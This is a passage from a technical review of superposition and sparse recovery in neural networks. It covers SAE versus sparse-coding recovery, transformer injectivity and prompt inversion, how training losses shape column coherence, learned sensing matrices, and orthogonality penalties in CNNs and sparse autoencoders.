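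The researchers could recover larger sets when the words were similar. They picked a word at random and averaged a random half of its nearest neighbours, leaving the other half as decoys. With 538,116 words in the dictionary, they recovered more than 90 similar words, compared with around 20 random ones at the same dimension. For instance, one 600-dimensional vector could store Wikipedia's list of 90 fruits. Random-matrix theory cannot predict this difference, because in a random matrix every set of a given size is equally likely to be recoverable. The difference fits the clock example, in which only the closest pairs form edges.

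### Sparse solvers and SAE encoders

Planted signals also let researchers compare an SAE's one-step encoder with solvers that work on each input separately. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an encoder with one linear map and one nonlinearity cannot recover every k-sparse vector for k ≥ 2, even when the measurement matrix has the restricted isometry property. The encoder's outputs before the nonlinearity lie in a space of at most d dimensions, which is too restrictive to reproduce all the sparse vectors.

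The main experiments were small, with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features. The score was the average correlation between each true feature's strength and its best match in the decoder's output. When the researchers supplied the true dictionary, the method that started from the SAE's output and optimised the strengths for each input scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding, which alternates between solving for the strengths and updating the atoms, scored over 10 percent higher than the SAE. The gap was larger in a test with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features.

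Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) separate errors in the dictionary from errors in the decoding more fully in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. They planted between 50 and 10,000 features with strengths between 0 and 1, and their test data contained combinations of features that never occurred together in training. For example, features 1 and 2 might occur together in training, and so might 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 would occur together only in the test. A linear probe for feature 1 can learn to rely on that feature's association with feature 2 and then fail on the new pair.

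Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran FISTA, an iterative method for the same objective as LASSO, on each input. Given the true dictionary, it achieved a correlation of at least 0.95 at every size in this comparison. When the dictionary also had to be learned, the correlation fell to about 0.3 at 10,000 features. Running FISTA on an SAE's dictionary instead of using the SAE's encoder hardly helped, because many of the learned atoms pointed in the wrong directions. They conclude that learning the dictionary is the main obstacle.

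The two studies agree on this point, since O'Neill and colleagues saw the clearest benefit from per-input optimisation when the dictionary was correct. More training data helped sparse coding but not SAEs. With 100 features, 10 of them active, and 47 dimensions, the correlation for sparse coding rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 examples, while the correlation for SAEs remained lower.

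Given these findings, a planted test on an SAE decoder can show only that sparse combinations of the learned atoms are recoverable. The test assumes that these atoms are the true features, but the network may use different ones.

The true features of real activations are unknown, so researchers use indirect measures. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on the outputs of each method for the language model Gemma 2 2B. Averaged over eight datasets, accuracy was 95.8 percent with sparse coding, 95.6 percent with the raw activations and 94.6 percent with an SAE. These differences are small, but the classifiers were not tested on new combinations of features, which had caused the largest failures in the planted tests.

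A method that recovers known sparse signals better does not necessarily learn more interpretable features. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries on GPT-2 activations and asked GPT-4o to explain each feature and then predict where it would activate. The median F1 score was around 0.6 for features from sparse coding and from the SAE, and 0.83 for features from an encoder with one hidden layer. The researchers suspect that they did not train the sparse coding model well.

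### Tokens and hidden states in transformers

No published experiment seems to have added up known token embeddings from a transformer, decoded the sum with a sparse solver and scored the recovered tokens. By the earlier estimate of about three seconds per linear program for 32,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, testing 500 passages would take only 25 minutes, and the random and shuffled controls would each take as long again. Results for word vectors don't show whether recovery would work for transformer embeddings, because transformers learn their embeddings with a different objective and GloVe already behaved differently from a closely related method.

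*Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) is the closest published work, but it runs orthogonal matching pursuit on the embeddings of Qwen 2.5 to transplant a tokenizer rather than to test recovery. It approximates one token's vector by a weighted sum of eight others. For the Chinese word for "reader", the selected tokens include "reader", "readers" and the Chinese words for "author" and "student", but also "retail" and "visually". The original vector was not built from a known set of tokens, so there is no correct support to compare these eight with.

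*Progressive Cramming* (2026) describes work by Kuratov and colleagues, who optimised a single input embedding until a transformer reproduced a chosen text of up to 1,568 tokens almost perfectly. They did not form the vector by summing the text's token embeddings, and they used the entire model as the decoder. The result measures how much the model can extract from a well-chosen vector, but does not show whether sums of embedding columns are decodable.

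### Why injectivity is a different property

A map is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a standard transformer language model, different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token. This does not show that superposed features are recoverable, because the theorem concerns whole prompts and does not assume that features are sparse or even that they exist.

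The proof treats the hidden state as a real-analytic (and so smooth) function of the model's weights. For two given prompts, the squared distance between their states is therefore zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with no volume. One choice of weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case. Random initial weights therefore avoid a collision with probability one, and a step of gradient descent cannot move a region with positive volume into the set where collisions occur. There are finitely many prompts up to the model's maximum length, so the conclusion holds for all of them at once.

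Injectivity, like a large spark, guarantees that two outputs differ, but not by how much. Suppose three words have the one-dimensional vectors 1, √2 and √3. Any two texts that differ in how often they use each word have different sums, because no nontrivial integer combination of these values is zero. One dimension is thus enough for injectivity, however many words are active. But 17 copies of the first word sum to 17 and 12 copies of the second to 16.97, so a small error would make them indistinguishable. If the words could have arbitrary real strengths, no sparse solver could recover them from these columns, since a single column can reproduce any sum.

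Nikolaou and colleagues also measured the distances between the states of 100,000 prompts, and found no two prompts with the same state in any model they tested. For Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. These distances give some idea of how much noise a prompt's state could tolerate, but they are between complete prompts, not combinations of features.

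Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the prompt but needs the hidden state at every position. Starting from the first position, it runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the observed state, then fixes that token and moves to the next position. On GPT-2 Small, it fully recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, averaging 28 seconds per prompt. It uses gradients to choose candidates; trying them in random order took over an hour.

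The search succeeds because only one token is unknown at each step and each guess can be checked by running the model. A sparse solver has to find many active features from one vector, using only the columns of W. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover a prompt efficiently from its final state alone.

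## How the training objective changes coherence

The cosines between the columns of a network's weight matrix depend partly on the training loss. Researchers have tested this by changing the loss of small networks, training a matrix for sparse recovery, and penalising the cosines directly.

### What pushes columns apart and what pulls them together

When a network reads each feature with its own column, the output for feature i includes interference from every other active feature j, proportional to the inner product w_iᵀw_j. If features are active independently, this interference is noise, and a reconstruction loss pushes w_i away from the other columns. If features i and j tend to occur together, as "December" and "Christmas" do, the same loss pulls their columns together.

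Weight decay further favours keeping only the directions in which the features vary most. Prieto and colleagues compare the total squared length of the columns of W in two solutions for n features in d dimensions. A network that keeps every feature separate and removes interference with a ReLU needs columns of length about 1, so their squared lengths add up to about n. If the network instead keeps only the d directions of greatest variation, WᵀW is a projection onto a d-dimensional subspace, and the squared lengths add up to its trace, d. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 and 1,000. Weight decay penalises this total, so it favours the projection, although the projection loses any variation outside those d directions.

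Their experiments fit this account. In networks trained on word lists, related words formed distinct clusters with 200 dimensions and weaker ones with 800, and adding weight decay brought the clusters back. In a smaller test with 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle, a network with a ReLU arranged the columns in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions and in opposite pairs when it had six to ten. Such pairs bring the mutual coherence close to 1, although the ReLU removes the interference between the two columns in each pair.

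### Why squared error can leave coherence undecided

In a forum post, Linda and Phil argue that squared error does not favor superposition. Suppose a network with a linear readout represents three features in two dimensions, and exactly one feature is active at a time, with strength 1. The network could drop one feature, which causes an error of 1 whenever that feature is active. It could give two features the same direction, in which case the best readout returns 1/2 for both when either is active. Or it could place the three directions 120 degrees apart. The best readout then returns 2/3 for the active feature and −1/3 for each of the others, so all three errors have size 1/3.

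| Arrangement of three features in two dimensions | Largest absolute cosine | Average squared error, summed over outputs | Average fourth-power error, summed over outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two orthogonal directions, one feature dropped | 0 (between the two kept) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Two features share a direction | 1 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Three directions 120 degrees apart | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/27 |

Linda and Phil checked particular cases and suspected that the tie in squared error holds in general when one feature is active. A short argument confirms this. If B is the readout matrix, the total squared error over the n possible inputs is the sum of the squared entries of BW − I. Because BW has rank at most d, this sum is at least n − d. Every W of rank d reaches that minimum when B is its pseudoinverse. A W that minimizes squared error can therefore have any mutual coherence from the smallest possible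 value up to 1.

Among solutions that tie on total squared error, a fourth-power loss is lowest when all the errors are equal. An error of 0.9 contributes 81 times as much to the loss as an error of 0.1 under squared error, and 6,561 times as much under the fourth power, so a rare large overlap has much more influence on training. As the power rises further, the loss depends increasingly on the largest error, much as mutual coherence depends on the largest cosine.

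Linda and Phil also trained linear networks with three to five features in two dimensions, five times for each of four losses. Under squared error, the arrangement varied from run to run, and vectors often nearly coincided. With one active feature, the fourth-power loss avoided positive and negative overlaps equally. Cross-entropy, the loss used in next-token prediction, arguably gave the best-separated vectors. But each of these inputs had only one correct answer. In next-token prediction, several tokens can often follow the same text, which pulls their unembedding columns together.

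The tie also depends on the linear readout. With a ReLU on the output, three directions 120 degrees apart give no error because the ReLU sets their negative inner products to zero, so squared error favours them over the alternatives. This is why Elhage and colleagues could obtain superposition with squared error in their toy networks. The claim that squared error does not favour superposition therefore does not hold for all networks with a nonlinear readout.

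### Small networks trained under both losses

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained networks with 50 hidden neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. Each input was nonzero 2 percent of the time. Under squared error, the networks learned the ReLU for half of the inputs and ignored the rest. With every higher exponent they tried, from 2.5 to 8, the networks spread the error almost evenly over all 100.

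In the fourth-power network, each feature activated its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 sets. To see how much the overlap between sets mattered, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built networks from five-neuron sets that they designed themselves. Random sets gave 1.90 times the trained network's loss. This fell to 1.36 times when they rearranged the sets so that pairs shared fewer neurons, and to 1.12 times when they also used every neuron equally often.

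Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks and used κ, from the affine collision test described earlier, to measure how many features could be active before affine probes failed. A probe can detect a feature with up to s features active exactly when κ is greater than s. The table gives κ for the hardest feature in networks with two features per dimension.

| Width d | κ, squared error | κ, fourth power | κ, untrained random columns | Fourth power divided by untrained |
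|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.000 | 4.49 | 3.16 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 1.002 | 6.02 | 4.43 | 1.36 |
| 200 | 1.015 | 8.04 | 6.24 | 1.29 |
| 400 | 1.065 | 10.51 | 8.91 | 1.18 |

In networks trained with squared error, at widths of 100 and above, probes can detect the hardest feature when it is the only one active but not when two features may be active. Borobia and colleagues attribute this failure to differences in column length. If one column is a hundredth as long as the others, a combination of the others can usually reproduce it with tiny coefficients, so its κ is barely above 1 even if no other column points in a similar direction. Mutual coherence ignores length, so the failure does not show that squared error raised coherence. The failure is consistent with the finding that networks trained this way ignore some features.

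The benefit of the fourth-power loss came from training the columns rather than the readout. When Borobia and colleagues froze random columns and trained only the readout, κ at width 100 was 4.12, slightly below the untrained value of 4.37 in that experiment. Training both raised κ to 6.01.

However, the relative advantage over random columns shrank as the networks grew. The absolute advantage peaked at 1.80 at width 200 and fell to 1.60 at width 400. Every network received 50,000 training steps, and the widest may have needed more. The leverage bound from the section on readouts limits κ for the hardest feature to 10.9 at width 50 and 29.3 at width 400. The trained networks reached 41 and 36 percent of these limits, respectively. Doubling the number of features per dimension to four lowered κ at width 200 from 8.04 to 5.62.

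### Matrices trained for sparse recovery

Wu, Dimakis and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Compressed Sensing Measurement Matrix via Gradient Unrolling*, trained W so that basis pursuit would recover vectors from a particular dataset. Basis pursuit solves an optimisation problem, so there is no easy way to calculate how a small change in W would change its answer. They replaced it during training with a fixed number of steps of the form

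z ← z − α(I − WᵀW) sign(z).

Moving z against sign(z) lowers the sum of its absolute entries. If the rows of W are orthonormal, multiplying the move by I − WᵀW removes the part that would change Wz, so z still fits the measurement h. Wu and colleagues trained W by backpropagating through these steps to minimize the squared difference between the original vector and the decoder's output. After training, they kept W but replaced the steps with an exact solver for nonnegative basis pursuit.

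The tests used three synthetic datasets and three real ones, made from employee records, Wikipedia labels and news text. For perfect recovery, random Gaussian matrices needed 1.1 to 3 times as many dimensions as the learned matrices. On the employee records, the learned matrices needed about half as many dimensions as a random matrix with a decoder that used the records' category structure.

On employee records scaled to length 1 and compressed to 120 dimensions, the decoder used in training had an error of 0.565, compared with 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the exact solver. Training with a weak decoder can therefore produce columns that work well with a much stronger one.

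These gains are specific to the training distribution. In a toy example, Wu and colleagues compressed 100 features into 10 dimensions but activated only the first 20 features, five at a time. The large entries of the learned W were concentrated in the first 20 columns. If those columns span the space and one of the other 80 is short enough, basis pursuit replaces the short column with a combination of the first 20, even when the short column's feature is the only one active. Such a matrix lacks the null space property at k = 1 but can still recover signals from the training distribution well. Good recovery after training is therefore weak evidence that W meets any worst-case condition.

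### Coherence and isometry penalties in image networks

Researchers working on image networks added compressed-sensing conditions to the training loss before SAEs became common. In *Can We Gain More from Orthogonality Regularizations in Training Deep CNNs?* (2018), Bansal, Chen and Wang compared several penalties on the difference between the Gram matrix WᵀW and the identity.

| Penalty on WᵀW − I | What it approximates | Limitation when n > d |
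|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared entries | Distance from orthonormal columns | At least n − d, and duplicate columns can reach this minimum |
| Largest absolute entry | Mutual coherence | Also depends on column lengths |
| Largest absolute eigenvalue | Restricted isometry constant at k = n | At least 1, and even W = 0 reaches this minimum |

The eigenvalue penalty, which Bansal and colleagues call spectral restricted isometry, sets k = n, so every vector counts as sparse. When n exceeds d, W sends some nonzero vector to zero, so the penalty cannot fall below 1. It equals 1 whenever W at most doubles the squared length of any vector. The exact penalty therefore does not measure whether small sets of columns are nearly orthogonal, as restricted isometry does at small k. Bansal and colleagues estimated the penalty by multiplying a random vector by WᵀW − I twice. This estimate depends on more than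 the largest eigenvalue, so it may still have an effect after the exact penalty reaches its minimum.

Many convolutional layers can have exactly orthonormal columns because, when each column is a filter, they have fewer columns than rows. For example, a layer with 64 3-by-3 filters over 64 input channels has 64 columns of 576 entries each. If those columns are orthonormal, the layer cannot be used to test superposition.

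Bansal and colleagues wanted more accurate and stable image classifiers, and did not test sparse recovery. The eigenvalue penalty worked best, and the largest improvement they highlighted was 2.31 percent in a WideResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The penalties helped early in training but could slightly reduce accuracy near the end, so they gradually weakened the penalties and removed them after 120 epochs. A network trained for 200 epochs therefore had no penalty for its last 80, and its final weights may not have kept the geometry that the penalty encouraged. *Towards Better Orthogonality Regularization with Disentangled Norm in Training Deep CNNs* (2023) continued this line of work.

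Ordinary training can also produce filters that roughly preserve the lengths of typical sparse vectors. In *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), Gilbert and colleagues tested VGGNet, an image classifier, for a structured form of restricted isometry that covers only sparse vectors whose nonzero entries follow a permitted pattern. When they multiplied sampled vectors by the filters, the ratio of output length to input length was centred on 1, with a slightly wider spread than for random filters.

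The same filters had coherences as high as 0.94 in one layer and 0.48 in another, and both values guarantee recovery only for k = 1. The two results are compatible because coherence depends on the worst pair of filters, while the length test used a sample of vectors.

### Sparse autoencoders with penalised cosines

More recent work applies such penalties to SAE decoders. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2025) does so to reduce feature absorption, in which a specific atom takes over part of a general atom's role. For example, an atom for words starting with "E" might stay off for "elephant" because the elephant atom already includes that direction. If the elephant atom is an equal mixture of two orthogonal features, one for "elephant" and one for starting with "E", its cosine with the first-letter atom is 0.71.

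At each step, the training method randomly splits the atoms into groups of 8,192, finds each atom's largest cosine with another atom in its group, and penalises the average square of these values. With 65,536 atoms there are eight groups, so any given pair falls in the same group about once in eight steps. This avoids computing the whole Gram matrix but still discourages close pairs.

In an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B activations with a penalty on cosine similarity between atoms, the average cosine between an atom and its nearest neighbour was 2.7 times lower than in an otherwise similar SAE, and close to the value for random directions. With about 70 active features per token, absorption fell by 65 percent and the share of variance explained was slightly lower. Mutual coherence could still be high, because a low average allows a few close pairs to remain. The penalty uses signed cosines, so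 it does not directly discourage opposite atoms. Even random directions of this shape would have a coherence of about 0.13, which guarantees recovery only up to k = 4 active features, far below the 70 in use.

*Superposition Without Interference?* penalises the sum of squared inner products between different atoms. For unit-length atoms, this penalty, like other average measures, can reach its minimum even when some atoms are duplicates. Each training step applied the penalty to 1,024 atoms chosen at random from 65,536, so any particular pair was included about once every 4,096 steps. The researchers then froze the decoder inside Gemma 2 2B and fine-tuned the language model around it.

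Accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems did not change significantly. When the researchers replaced the feature for one person's name with the feature for another, the new name appeared in the answer 74.9 percent of the time with the strongest penalty, compared with 62.2 percent without a penalty.

Other measures of interference were less consistent. The wording of answers before and after the swap overlapped by 0.773 with the strongest penalty and 0.763 without one, but by only 0.746 and 0.730 with two weaker penalties. The results show that a model can adapt to a less coherent dictionary on a narrow task, but because fine-tuning changed the model, they don't establish that the original model's features were nearly orthogonal.

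### When the similarity is real

A penalty on cosines can lower coherence by replacing the true features with different ones. Suppose the true directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), whose cosine is 0.6. A dictionary with atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) has coherence 0 and can reconstruct every activation exactly. But when only the second feature is active, with strength 1, this dictionary represents it with coefficients 0.6 and 0.8. A recovery guarantee would ensure that a decoder finds those two coefficients, but not that it identifies the single active feature.

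The replacement also uses an extra atom. In an SAE with a fixed number of active atoms, this leaves one fewer atom for other features and may lower the explained variance. The small loss of explained variance in OrtSAE is consistent with this, but the penalty could also have caused it by making training harder.

The elephant example has almost the same geometry, but separating the atoms is an improvement there. Cosines alone therefore cannot show whether a penalty removes redundancy or real similarity. The fall in absorption is evidence that OrtSAE removes some redundancy, but not that all the similarity it removes is redundant. The results of Prieto and colleagues give a reason to expect real similarity between features that often occur together.

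*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* reports that in SAEs for the vision network Inception-v1, a meaningful fraction of atoms have a very close neighbour. Some of these neighbouring atoms may represent different values of one continuous feature. If that feature lies on a circle, at most six atoms can be placed on it without any pair having a cosine above 0.5. Under that limit, the SAE must combine atoms to represent the values in between.

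Some SAE designs discourage only certain overlaps between features. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises the inner product between one feature's encoder vector and another's decoder column, and only for top-level features. Two decoder columns can remain similar as long as each encoder vector is nearly orthogonal to the other feature's column. The matching-pursuit SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* is designed to reduce interference between levels of a hierarchy but allow it among features on the same level.

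Synthetic activations could test whether a coherence penalty removes real similarity between atoms. An experimenter would choose true atoms with known cosines, some of them similar, generate activations from them, and train SAEs with and without the penalty. If the penalised SAE's cosines fall below the true ones and it identifies the active features less accurately than the unpenalised SAE, the penalty has removed real similarity.
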